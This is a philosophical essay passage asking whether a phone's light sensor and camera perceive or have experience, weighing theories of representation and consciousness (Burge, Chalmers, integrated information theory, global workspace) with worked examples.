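Burge also objects that, on theories based on function, representation occurs almost everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations. Peter Schulte calls this the breadth-of-application problem and borrows from Burge to solve it. He keeps the idea that functions explain content but adds that a system must have a constancy mechanism to produce sensory representations. On his view, all other representations presuppose sensory ones, so a creature without constancies has no representations.

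Schulte and Burge would mostly agree about which animals perceive, but they disagree about why. Burge treats representation as a basic notion that psychology is justified in using and that needs no biological explanation. Schulte wants to explain it through functions and mechanisms. Schulte's account is easier to apply to a phone because it depends on what the parts do and how they came to do it.

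Patrick Butlin has suggested dropping the constancy requirement and instead requiring that the system using the signal have one process that generates behaviour and another that fits the behaviour to the surroundings. It is unclear whether the phone meets this requirement. It arguably has both processes, because the screen lights up without the controller, which only adjusts it to the conditions. But Butlin's proposal was about organisms, and a lit screen may not be behaviour in the relevant sense.

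### The camera's white balance

The phone's camera is a harder case for Burge and Schulte than its light sensor. Light from an incandescent bulb contains more red and less blue than daylight, so a white page under the bulb reflects orange-tinted light into the camera. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light and corrects the picture so that the page looks white.

The problem with the two sheets of paper recurs in each colour channel. Leaving out constants, the signal in a channel is the light multiplied by the reflectance. Suppose the bulb gives 1.5 units of red, 1.0 of green and 0.5 of blue. A light grey card that reflects 60 percent of each sends the camera 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Under a neutral light with 1 unit of each colour, an orange card that reflects 90 percent of the red, 60 percent of the green and 30 percent of the blue sends the same three values.

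One well-known method assumes that the colours of a whole scene average out to grey. If the scene under the bulb reflects 40 percent of each colour on average, the camera's average signal is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which matches the proportions of the bulb's light. The camera divides by those proportions, and the card comes out at 0.6 in every channel, which is grey. Under the neutral light, the average is 0.4 in each channel, so the camera makes no correction and the orange card stays orange.

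The method fails when the orange card fills the frame. The average is then 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the same as the light from the grey card under the bulb, so the camera turns the orange card grey. This resembles a visual illusion. A single assumption about the world explains both why the camera usually gets colours right and why it gets this one wrong. Ganson and colleagues describe assumptions that explain both success and error as a reason to think that a sensory system has representations. White balance appears to have the constancy that the light sensor lacks.

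Burge could reply that the camera only adjusts numbers so that a picture will look right to a person. In his account, a perceptual state picks out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, as in "that surface is orange". The simple method described here multiplies the whole image by three numbers and does not pick out any surfaces. The objection is fair for white balance alone, but it is weaker for a phone that then finds and labels objects in the picture, for instance in an app that tells a colour-blind user which shirt is green. The app assigns the corrected colour to a particular shirt and can be wrong about that shirt.

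### Whose perception it would be

Even a phone with such an app may fail another of Burge's conditions. He holds that perceptions belong to the whole animal, although the processes that produce them occur in its parts. Perceptions guide what the whole animal does, such as eating, finding its way, mating and escaping danger.

Some philosophers use a similar distinction against Burge. They accept that the visual system contains representations but say that these only make perception possible and are not themselves perceptions. According to Ganson and colleagues, Burge gives two replies. First, psychologists who study these representations say that they are explaining perception. Second, they test their theories against what people report seeing, which would make little sense if the representations did not belong to the person. The second reply offers little support for saying that the app perceives.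 The app can announce that the shirt is green, but the announcement is just its output, and nobody has shown that the phone contains a subject whose perception is being reported.

The phone has little behaviour of its own for perception to guide. It doesn't look for food or avoid being dropped, and its user usually decides where it goes. The same camera and software in a delivery robot could steer the whole machine around obstacles and back to its charger. If perception belongs to an individual because of coordinated behaviour, the robot has a much better claim to perceive than the phone, even when their cameras process light identically. If the individual must be an animal, both are excluded for that reason, whether or not they have perceptual constancy.

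Another obstacle is that engineers gave the camera its functions. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, read Burge as accepting that every sensory state, including every perception, has a biologically evolved function. This would exclude all phones, whatever their cameras can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a different reason for discounting designers. A theory meant to explain how anything comes to be about anything can't rely on functions that depend on an engineer's thoughts, because those thoughts are already about something.

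That second reason shows that a theory of representation can't start with a light sensor, but it doesn't rule out that the sensor represents something. A fuel gauge also gets its function from engineers, yet it can misrepresent how much petrol is left and cause drivers to run out.

Requiring a biological history also fits poorly with treating constancy as the mark of perception, because much of the interest in constancies came from engineering. Ganson and colleagues trace it to machine vision researchers, who wanted robots to recover true properties of their surroundings from images. David Marr, the vision scientist on whose work Burge draws, thought of human vision in the same way. If history is essential, the requirement applies to people too. Philosophers discuss Swampman, an imaginary exact physical copy of a person, formed by accident in a swamp. On the usual theories of function, his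 eyes have no functions, so he sees nothing, although his friends couldn't tell the difference. Some defenders of these theories accept that result.

The line between evolved and designed functions may not be sharp. Several philosophers allow functions to come from learning as well as from evolution. When engineers train a network to correct colours, they choose what counts as an error, but training keeps the settings that reduce errors, and nobody chooses most of those settings by hand. Someone who says that white balance has no function "of its own" would need to explain why the engineers' choice of what counts as an error matters more than the selection of settings during training.

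### Disputes about the constancy test

Ganson and colleagues argue that constancy is not necessary for perception. When people judge distance by comparing the images in their two eyes, they recover depth from flat images, which looks like a clear case of perception. Yet the mechanism is not a constancy mechanism and could in principle work without one. A phone with two rear cameras can use the same geometry:

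distance = focal length × separation of the lenses / shift between the images.

If the focal length is 3,000 pixels, the lenses are 10 millimetres apart and the object shifts by 30 pixels between the two images, the object is one metre away. The phone has estimated the distance to something outside itself without holding any property constant.

Burge answers that this kind of vision has its own constancy, for distance. A red circle, a blue square and a moving black body stimulate the eyes differently, but a person can see all of them as equally far away. Ganson and colleagues object that psychologists do not count every such stability as a constancy. A surface's shade also looks the same when the surface changes shape, but psychologists don't call that lightness constancy, because the visual system doesn't have to separate causes that are mixed together in the signal. If Burge counts distance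 as a constancy, he seems to be stretching the term to save his theory. He could instead give up the claim that perception requires constancy, which he presented partly as a conjecture, and say that perception begins wherever a system goes beyond an ambiguous signal. Ganson and colleagues deny that this would be enough for genuine representation either.

Adams and Maher deny that constancy is sufficient. A constancy mechanism takes varied signals and produces one response that tracks something further away. This is more complicated than what a photodiode does, but they do not see why that should turn a response into a representation. When the camera turns the orange card grey, its program has run exactly as written, and one could say that the error exists only for the people who wanted an orange picture. Adams and Maher make a similar point about a fossil, which can mislead a palaeontologist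 but isn't itself mistaken about the dinosaur. They think that constancy mechanisms on their own, like the fossil, represent things only to the people who interpret them.

Burge can answer that psychologists, unlike palaeontologists describing a fossil, need the notion of error to explain what they study. They explain an illusion by showing how a process that normally gives the right answer gave a wrong one. That is a good reply for human vision, but it also supports the case that a camera perceives, because engineers explain the grey card in the same way.

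The constancies may also involve nothing beyond the signal. When the lighting changes, a cone cell in the eye often responds to two neighbouring surfaces in nearly the same ratio as before. The 4-to-1 ratio between the sheets of paper is also already present in the light that reaches the viewer. If vision simply responds to such ratios, it registers a more complicated feature of the stimulus, and the distinction between registration and perception becomes less clear. Experiments have also found that people systematically misjudge shape and distance even when plenty of information is available, so vision may recover the real properties of things less often than Burge's account suggests. Burge can reply that getting from a ratio to a particular shade takes something like the rule that the brightest surface is white, and that systematic errors are still errors about the world. This reply works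 best for specific shades and leaves open how much of the rest of perception needs such a rule.

### The case for drawing the line lower

In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga (2016) argues that even very simple organisms have genuine representations. On the theory he uses, a state is a representation if one part of the organism (the sender) has the biological function of producing it when some condition holds, and another part (the receiver) has the biological function of responding to that state.

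Burge objected that talk of representation adds nothing once we have explained a simple system by its causes and functions. Artiga replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it works only if representation is something more than those functions, which Artiga denies. If being a representation just is having a certain arrangement of functions, then explaining a system by those functions already explains it by what it represents. Similarly, explaining something in terms of H₂O does not make an explanation in terms of water redundant.

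He also considers the idea that a real representation must track one thing through many different signs. Piping plovers, which are small shorebirds, use a distracting display to lead predators away from their nests, taking account of a predator's distance, line of approach and how threatening it is. Argentine ants, by contrast, recognise their dead by a few chemical cues. In one experiment that Artiga describes, researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, and workers carried 90 percent of the pupae to the refuse pile. One could say that the ants correctly detected the chemicals and represented nothing about death, and that the covered sensor likewise correctly detected darkness.

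Artiga thinks this doesn't explain why the ants respond to the chemicals. The behaviour evolved because it removes corpses, and other species remove theirs using different cues. An explanation has to mention dead ants, not just the chemicals, to show what these species have in common. Even if the ants represented only the chemicals, he adds, that would still be a representation, though of something nearer.

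This last point is the strongest objection to treating the covered sensor as proof that nothing in the phone represents anything. The reading is correct about the light at the sensor, which may show only that it represents that light. But a critic can ask how the sensor could then be wrong, other than by breaking down. In *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), a reply to Artiga, Schulte argues that the liberal view faces a more serious explanatory challenge than the one Artiga answered, and that Artiga's defence does not meet it.

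Artiga accepts some surprising results, including that hormones represent conditions in the body. His theory doesn't automatically extend to phones, because it requires biological functions. But someone who also accepted functions that come from engineers would have little reason to apply the theory to ants and not to phones. The light sensor sends a number whose function is to vary with the light, and the controller's function is to respond to that number, so the number would count as a representation even without constancy.

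## Views on which a very simple device may have experience

A device could represent the light, and even be wrong about it, without feeling anything. But a few philosophers and neuroscientists think that even something as simple as a thermostat could have experience. They mean that there may be something it is like to be a thermostat, however faint, not that it thinks or gets bored.

Chalmers came to this idea because he couldn't find anything that experience clearly requires and a thermostat clearly lacks. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi came to it through integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about a phone.

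### Chalmers's thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed a small artificial neural network as a model of consciousness. His example was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers answered, half in jest, that if a few simple units were enough for such a model, one should be too. He asked what it is like to be a thermostat, which also takes an input, transforms it in a simple way and produces an output.

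In the serious part of his reply, he looked for the least that experience requires. Requiring the ability to report an experience is too strict, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they can't report. Requiring the ability to think about one's experiences also seems too strict. People seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about it, and a dog might see things without being able to monitor its own seeing. Complexity fails as a requirement for a different reason. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do, and someone who says that experience requires it must likewise explain why.

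Chalmers then looked at processes that produce experience in people, such as those behind colour vision. Their essential features seemed to be telling things apart and making the result available to the whole system for controlling behaviour. A thermostat tells hot from cold and acts on the difference, so he thought it "just possible" that there is something it is like to be one.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) speculated that wherever a physical system carries information, there is also experience with a matching structure. A system carries information in his sense when differences in its state have different effects on something else. His thermostat has three such states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, so it would have three different experiences. He compared them to seeing only black, white or grey, but added that even this credits the thermostat with too much,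 because a visual field has dimensions. The thermostat's experience would be more like a bare "flash", without thoughts or concepts.

On this principle, the auto-brightness controller would have at least three experiences, and probably more, because the light level it stores can take many values. The bare photodiode would also have some, because light changes its current. Even a rock carries information as it expands and contracts, though Chalmers preferred to say that the rock contains systems with experience rather than that the rock itself has any.

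He also argued from progressively simpler animals. If a mouse has experience, it is hard to see why a fish or a slug shouldn't. Perception becomes simpler at each step, and experience presumably does too, so the simplest experience might belong to a system with the simplest perception. Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, paraphrases the argument by asking why a billion neurons would be conscious but not a million, or a million but not a thousand.

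Chalmers found it odd that a system of n elements could have no experience while one of n + 1 elements had some. Baldness has no exact cutoff because "bald" is a vague word, but he thought it much less plausible that there could be no definite answer to whether a system has experience. He also held that experience is a fundamental property, and the other fundamental properties we know of occur throughout the universe, even in very simple systems.

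Many people reject the idea that a thermostat could have experience because they know how every part of it works and see nothing for experience to do. Chalmers replied that the same will be true of the brain once scientists understand it completely. His reply depends on his naturalistic dualism, the view that experience is additional to the physical facts and connected to them by laws of nature. Someone who expects neuroscience to explain experience has no reason to accept this comparison between brains and thermostats.

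Chalmers was much less committed to the idea that thermostats have experience than to his dualism, and he called the issue "very much open". He allowed that only some information might come with experience, such as information that a system amplifies so that it has large effects. He also suggested that simple systems might have only "protoexperience", an unfamiliar property that could be an ingredient of experience without itself being experience.

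### No clear minimum and no minimum

Chalmers's survey of possible requirements for experience doesn't rule out a minimum. If dogs have experience, then it doesn't require speech, but it could still require any of the many things that dogs and people share and thermostats lack. Chalmers acknowledged that there might be a crucial ingredient somewhere on the scale, though he could see no obvious one.

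*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* proposes such an ingredient by treating consciousness as an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living, which would rule out experience in most non-living things. Chalmers doubted that being alive could matter in principle, since he thought a silicon brain could be conscious. That is a good reply to the view that experience requires living tissue, but it is weaker against the view that experience exists because it helps a creature stay alive, since a thermostat doesn't have to keep itself alive.

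It is also unclear whether a thermostat meets the requirement Chalmers was left with after his search. It distinguishes hot from cold, but he also mentioned making that information available to the overall system, and a thermostat has hardly any system beyond its switch. The same doubt applies to the auto-brightness controller.

The argument about n and n + 1 elements is stronger, but it depends on the extra element being just one more of the same. Sometimes a single addition changes what kind of system it is. For example, current flows in a circuit only once the last piece of wire is in place, even though that piece is like the others. A threshold for experience would not be arbitrary if the extra element made a comparable difference, as an element that closes a loop does in integrated information theory.

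### From one bit to a loop

Tononi has revised integrated information theory several times, and his verdict on photodiodes has changed. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015), a critique of the theory, quotes the thought experiment Tononi used to introduce it. A person and a photodiode both face a screen that is either lit or dark. The photodiode distinguishes only two states, so when it registers "dark" it rules out one alternative. The person who sees darkness also rules out every other scene they could have seen. Tononi concluded that the person is more conscious because they rule out more alternatives.

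Ruling out one of two equally likely states gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. Tononi accepted in 2008 that a binary photodiode therefore "is not completely unconscious, but rather enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness" (quoted in Lombardi and López, 2018, *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*).

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, set a stricter condition. They began with features they took to be self-evident in any experience, such as being unified and having definite borders, and asked what a physical system must be like to have them. They concluded that every part of the system must both affect the rest and be affected by it. They compared such a system to a company's board. An employee who transcribes recordings of the meetings is affected by the board but can't influence it, so he isn't part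 of it.

In integrated information theory, Φ (phi) measures how much a system's causal structure would lose if someone cut the system in two at its weakest point, blocking influence in one direction only. A "complex" is a set of elements with a higher Φ than any set that overlaps it, and the theory holds that only complexes have experience. On this theory, Φ gives the amount of experience, and the causal structure determines what the experience is like.

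Their minimally conscious "photodiode" has two parts, a detector D and a predictor P. D receives two light inputs, e₁ and e₂, and a signal from P. Each is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and D needs at least two of the three to turn on. P copies D one step later:

D′ = 1 if e₁ + e₂ + P ≥ 2, and otherwise 0

P′ = D

The prime marks the value at the next step. In this example, the light rises and then falls:

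| Step | Light inputs on | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, one input is on and D stays off. At step 4, one input is again on, but D stays on because P is now also on. P acts as a memory. It also makes D more sensitive to the next light, which is why Oizumi and colleagues call it a predictor.

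They give this device a Φ of 1, which can be worked out by hand. Suppose that one light input is on and that D and P are both on. With one input on, D takes the state P had one step earlier, so D being on shows that P was on then. It also guarantees that P will be on one step later. Without that information, P would be equally likely to be on or off at either step. The theory measures the difference as the amount of probability that has to move from "off" to "on", which is ½ for the past and ½ for the future. D's own integrated information is the smaller of these two values, so it is also ½. The same calculation gives ½ for P.

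Now cut the connection from P to D. D's state no longer reveals anything about P's past, and P's state no longer affects D's future. Because the theory takes the smaller of the two values, both parts drop to zero. The loss for each part is its ½ multiplied by its distance from a state of complete ignorance, which is ½ + ½ = 1. Cutting the other connection does the same damage, so

Φ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

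### When the loop does nothing

Oizumi and colleagues state their result for a device with one external input on. This condition matters because, under the rule for D, P affects D only when exactly one input is on. Whatever P is, D′ is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if both are off, since P alone can't reach the threshold.

The theory treats the light inputs as background conditions, so Φ must be calculated with them fixed at their actual values. In steady darkness or steady full light, the connection from P to D then makes no difference, and Φ is zero. The "minimally conscious photodiode" would therefore have experience in half-light but lose it in steady full light.

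This is consistent with the theory. In the 2014 version, a system can have experience with every element off, because experience depends on whether the parts could affect one another, not on whether they are active. This is still a strange result for a light detector, since the strongest light would end its experience. Chalmers had wondered whether a thermostat that stays in one state could have experience, and had leaned towards thinking some activity was necessary.

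### Experience without light

A one-way photodiode has no experience in the 2014 theory. Its detector D sends a signal to an output O, but nothing in the device affects D and O affects nothing in the device, so Φ is zero. Oizumi and colleagues extend this to any system in which signals travel only forwards, however large it is. They built a forward-only counterpart to a looped network with a Φ of 0.76. The two networks turn the same inputs into the same outputs for at least four time steps, but only the looped one would have experience under the theory.

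The bare photodiode in a phone works like the one-way version, since light changes its current, which goes to the converter. If we treat the photodiode as a single element, it can't be a complex, because it can't be divided into parts. Its material might contain tiny complexes. Koch suggested in a 2012 book that even protons and neutrons have some integrated information, but an experience in a proton would not be the photodiode's experience.

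Even in the looped device, nothing about the experience means "light". Oizumi and colleagues point out that a thermistor, which responds to temperature, or a detector of blue light would have exactly the same experience if it had the same wiring. From the inside, the states of D and P concern only each other. They describe the experience roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". The experience doesn't change when D and P switch on or off, as long as one input stays on.

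The looped photodiode would therefore have experience without perceiving light or anything else outside itself. This is the reverse of the cases that interested Burge, who thinks that much of human perception happens without consciousness. The device also differs from Chalmers's thermostat, which would have a different experience in each of its three states. Neither theory supports the idea that a light sensor experiences brightness.

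### The phone's circuits

The auto-brightness controller looks much more like the looped photodiode than the one-way version. A simplified controller with only two screen settings, bright and dim, follows D's rule, with the stored setting in place of P. Because of hysteresis, the stored setting matters only for readings between the two thresholds, just as P matters only when one light input is on.

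But the controller's loop exists in software. The processor fetches the accepted light level from memory, compares it with the new reading and writes a result, using circuits that it also uses for other programs. There is no loop of wires between one part that stores the level and another that compares it. The theory applies to physical elements and their connections, so the loop in the program doesn't count.

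Cerullo reports that Tononi and Koch draw the same conclusion about brains, claiming that an electronic device with brain-like connections and dynamics would be conscious, but that an ordinary digital computer simulating the same brain would not. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay and colleagues in Tononi's group later modelled a simple computer that could exactly reproduce the behaviour of another small system, and found that the two had different causal structures. According to the theory, their experiences would therefore differ.

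The processor may still contain loops. Each cell in its fast memory typically consists of two inverters, circuits that turn "on" into "off" and the reverse, each with its output connected to the other's input. If we count each inverter as one element and leave out the rest of the chip, the calculation is the same as for D and P, and Φ is again 1. Eight megabytes of this memory contain about 67 million such pairs. If none of them belonged to a larger complex, the phone would contain that many tiny experiences. A pair storing part of the light level would have the same kind of experience as one storing part of a photograph.

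Finding out whether those pairs are separate complexes would require a calculation that nobody can carry out for a whole chip. Oizumi and colleagues show with a six-element network that parts can have more integrated information than the whole. In that case, under the theory, only the parts have experience. A chip built from many separate modules might break up in the same way, and the phone as a whole would then have no experience.

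The value of Φ also depends on the version of the theory. The Φ of 1 comes from the 2014 version, while IIT 4.0, which Larissa Albantakis and colleagues published in 2023, uses a different measure of information. Both versions require causes and effects within the system, and under both a one-way chain has no experience.

Chalmers would treat the controller differently. He argues that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experience, whatever they are made of, and that running the right program would be enough for a conscious mind. On his view, running software doesn't in itself count against the controller. Suppose an engineer replaced the program with a small circuit containing a physical loop, and the screen behaved exactly as before. According to the theory, the new controller could have experience for the first time. For Chalmers, the replacement need not make any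 difference to experience, provided that the circuit had the same organisation as the program. Both sides mean the same thing by experience, so their disagreement is not just about words, but watching the screen would not settle it.

### Whose information it is

Searle criticized the theory in a 2013 review of Koch's book. He argued that the information in a photodiode exists only for someone who knows what the device does, just as the information in a computer exists for its users. If information depends on a conscious observer, it can't explain consciousness. He also applied the argument to smartphones.

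Koch and Tononi (2013) replied in *Can a photodiode be conscious?*, a letter to The New York Review of Books. They agreed that consciousness doesn't depend on an observer, and said that the theory starts from that fact. They also agreed that information in Claude Shannon's sense, the usual one in engineering, is relative to an observer. They argued that integrated information is different because it consists of differences that make a difference to the system itself. They added that only local maxima of integrated information count, so each person in the United States can be conscious without the country as a whole being conscious.

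The looped photodiode supports their reply. When one light input is on, P's state determines D's next state, even if nobody has ever looked at the device or called its states "on" and "off". This is why Lombardi and López call the theory's information causal. Finding it requires changing the parts and seeing what follows, because watching which states tend to occur together isn't enough.

In integrated information theory, what counts as a part of a system isn't up to the observer, because the right level of description is the one with the highest Φ. This applies even though a circuit designer treats a range of voltages as "on", while a physicist might describe the same circuit electron by electron.

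Searle was not persuaded, and insisted that the information in phones and protons is "all in the eye of the beholder". He said that the photodiode by itself knows nothing. The 2014 paper is closer to him on this point than the letter suggests, because in it Oizumi and colleagues agree that "light" is the observer's description and not part of the device's experience.

His other objection is harder to answer. He asked why having integrated information should feel like anything, even if physics alone determined a system's integrated information. The answer in Tononi's theory is that the experience is identical to the causal structure. But D and P would affect each other in the same way whether or not that were true, so the device itself gives no reason to accept it. Support for the identity has to come from the supposedly self-evident features of experience or from evidence about brains.

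### Aaronson's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it is too much to ask any scientific theory to explain why experience exists, but that a good theory should at least identify which systems have experience and match common sense about clear cases. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he objected that integrated information theory counts systems that do almost nothing as more conscious than a person. He didn't object to the theory giving a photodiode or thermostat a tiny amount of consciousness.

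His argument used an older definition of Φ, which measures how much each half of a system affects the other. For example, suppose a circuit holds two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 4. At the next step it replaces a with a + b and b with a + 2b, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. If b stays fixed while a takes each of its five values, the second result also takes five different values, so the first number affects the second by log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The effect in the other direction is the same size, for a total of about 4.6 bits, the most that two such numbers can hold.

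Aaronson showed that similar arithmetic works for very long lists. With n numbers, each with p possible values, he built a system for which

Φ = (n / 2) × log₂ p,

or half of all the information in it. If n were about 10¹⁴, he estimated, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the human brain. Yet the system only multiplies and adds, much like the error-correcting codes that let a CD player cope with damaged data. He argued that circuits whose parts each have only a few connections could achieve much the same effect.

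Tononi accepted the conclusion and offered an even simpler example, a large square grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi agreed such a grid would be conscious. The grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with 100 times as many gates has about 10 times the Φ. In a single line of gates, Φ stays tiny however long the line is.

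Tononi defended this by arguing that common sense has often been wrong about nature, as it was about the Sun going round the Earth. Aaronson replied that some clear cases help to fix what a word means. If a new thermometer gave a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, people would throw it away rather than conclude that science had overturned common sense about heat. Aaronson thinks the fact that people are conscious and toasters aren't helps to fix the meaning of "conscious" in the same way.

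The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can check a thermometer in many independent ways, while the only consciousness anyone observes directly is their own. Some people are also much less sure than Aaronson that toasters are not conscious. But Tononi has the same problem, because he has no independent way to check his claim that the grid is conscious.

Tononi's best evidence comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. It has about 69 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. The theory can explain this, because the cerebellum consists of modules with few connections between them. Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum had no separate consciousness of its own. Tononi had just rejected common sense as a way to judge whether the grid was conscious, so he could not consistently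 rely on it to rule out consciousness in the cerebellum.

People who lose the cerebellum can still say what they see and feel, which is good evidence that it contributes little to the experience they report. This supports the theory, but only for experience that somebody can report. Neither the grid nor the photodiode can report anything, so nobody has been able to check the theory's claim that they have experience.

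Tononi argued that a blank wall looks rich in structure, with every point above, below or beside others, and that a grid of logic gates has the causal relations needed to create such an experience of space. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks structured, with its points ordered from left to right, but under Tononi's theory, a line of gates is not conscious. He added that the fact that seeing a wall feels like something doesn't imply that being a wall does.

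### What the evidence about brains supports

Cerullo questions whether the brain evidence favours Tononi's theory. He doesn't share Tononi's intuition that an experience gets its character from all the alternatives it rules out. Brains do distinguish an enormous number of states, but he argues that they would do so even if the theory were false, because their function is to represent information.

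To test the successes of Tononi's theory, Cerullo invented a rival that measures consciousness by how much information circulates in loops. Like Tononi's theory, it implies that the cerebellum is unconscious and that cutting the connection between the brain's hemispheres creates two consciousnesses. Cerullo called his rival trivial and concluded that facts like these don't support Tononi's theory in particular. The 2014 version of Tononi's theory also requires loops, so a supporter could say that Cerullo had rediscovered part of it. But his point still weakens the case for a conscious photodiode, because evidence that loops matter in a brain doesn't show that a loop of two elements is enough, let alone that Φ is the right way to measure one.

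Cerullo also used an argument that Chalmers made famous. In this thought experiment, someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with tiny machines that do the same job, and the machines' calculations run on a computer in which signals only travel forwards. According to the theory, the person's experience must fade or suddenly stop, even though they keep behaving normally and saying that nothing has changed. Cerullo finds this hard to believe. Supporters can reply that the theory openly allows systems that behave like us and feel nothing, but then they must explain how someone could be so wrong about their own experience during part of the replacement.

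He argues that the theory is at best about "protoconsciousness", a view closer to Chalmers's cautious suggestion. If he is right, even a looped photodiode with a Φ of 1 might have only an ingredient of experience.

The theory remains controversial. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, and in 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a commentary repeating the criticism, along with a reply from the theory's supporters. Lombardi and López had argued earlier that critics often judge it as a philosophy of mind when they should treat it as a scientific theory with testable predictions. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, the Cogitate Consortium tested some of those predictions by recording brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Supporters of the theory helped design the study, as did supporters of global workspace theory, which holds that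 information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Activity at the back of the cortex reflected how long an image stayed in view, as Tononi's theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony between areas there that it also predicted. Global workspace theory failed some of its tests too. Because the study was about human vision, it affects the case for a conscious photodiode only by making Tononi's general theory more or less credible.

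## Views on which awareness needs a larger system or a living body

Global workspace theory, the other theory in the Cogitate study, requires a conscious system to have much more than a loop between two parts. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed it in the 1980s, pictured the brain as a collection of specialised processes, such as recognising faces, planning movements and finding words, which mostly work without consciousness. These processes share a workspace that can hold very little at a time. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and the workspace broadcasts it to all the processes.

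### A light reading in the operating system

A phone seems to do something similar. Android sends each new light reading to every program that has requested them, which can include the brightness controller, a photography app and an app that checks whether houseplants get enough light. But a workspace must also have limited capacity, information must compete to enter it, and the broadcast must change what the receivers do.

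Android can deliver the light level and the step count within the same second. People can notice much less at once. Someone counting the passes in a basketball video can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, offered an explanation based on a simulated network of brain cells. Activity in the network could suddenly jump to a high level and sustain itself, and while that lasted, it could block signals from outside. On a phone, a loud noise at the microphone doesn't stop a light reading from reaching the apps that requested it.

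The reading also has little effect once it arrives. The photography app changes its exposure, the houseplant app stores a number, and neither app affects the other. When a person notices that the room has gone dark, they may put down their book, remember the washing on the line and ask someone whether it's raining. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block linked his idea of access consciousness to information being available for different uses in this way.

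Other parts of a phone come closer to a workspace. Apps have to request control of the sound, and only one is supposed to have it at a time. When a navigation app takes control to announce a turn, the music app gets a signal to lower its volume. The apps compete for limited capacity, but the signal doesn't include which turn is coming. By contrast, Android announces battery saver to any app that listens for it, and many apps then do less in the background, but the announcement doesn't have to compete with anything else.

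The theory rules out awareness in the light sensor, and probably in the ordinary phone, but not in machines in principle, because an engineer could build a system that combined all three features.

### Monitoring one's own states

Under higher-order theory, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. In the best-known version, by the philosopher David Rosenthal, a person consciously sees red when they see red and also have the thought that they are seeing red, without having consciously inferred it. That thought is usually not conscious itself.

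Android attaches a code to sensor readings that shows how reliable they are. The code gives information about one of the phone's own states, but it doesn't represent the phone as seeing light. That would require some representation of the phone as a subject and of the reading as something like a perception.

The sensor's reading might also have to be a mental state before a monitor could make it conscious. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that a rock doesn't become conscious when somebody has a thought about it, so it is puzzling that a thought should make a mental state conscious. A common reply is that only mental states can become conscious in this way. If so, adding a monitor to the light sensor won't make its reading conscious unless the reading is already a perception, and Burge and his critics disagreed about whether it is.

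Block rejects the theory for a different reason. He thinks young infants and animals have experiences without this kind of self-awareness. Its supporters can answer that the required thought may be very simple, with only a minimal idea of oneself. But a simpler thought would also be easier for an engineer to build into a phone.

A brain has limited resources, so it has to attend to some signals at the expense of others. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that it controls this attention with a simplified model, the attention schema. The model leaves out the neurons and describes attention as a vague inner grasp of things. According to his attention schema theory, people rely on this description and so become convinced that they have an inner experience of whatever they attend to. Graziano thinks that a machine with the right kind of schema would be conscious in the same sense.

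The light sensor has no attention to model, because it adds up all the light that reaches it. The camera has a little attention. When it finds a face, it adjusts the focus and exposure for that part of the picture and draws a square around the face. The square's position records where the camera is focusing, but the phone has no general model of what attention is, and nothing in it would lead it to claim awareness of the face.

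Part of what Graziano requires is easy to build. In 2021 he and Andrew Wilterson trained a simulated agent to catch a ball falling through visual noise. The agent could clear the noise from only one small patch at a time. It learned to move the patch well when it had a signal showing where the patch was, and did much worse without one. That signal was a rudimentary attention schema, but the agent had no way to describe itself as aware of anything.

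### The small network argument

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) questioned whether the conditions set by most theories of consciousness then available are enough. They argued that for each theory, someone could design a tiny network that meets the conditions but "to which one would not like to assign consciousness". Two neurons connected to each other are enough for a theory based on feedback. For a theory based on linking perception to action, their example was a thermostat with two neurons, one to sense the temperature and one to switch the heater.

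They also described a network of about seven neurons in which signals compete until one wins. A simplified version shows how it works. Let three units receive signals for light, sound and movement. At each step, every unit loses half the combined strength of the other two, and none can fall below zero:

xᵢ′ = max(0, xᵢ − ½ × the sum of the other two)

| Step | Light | Sound | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
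| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

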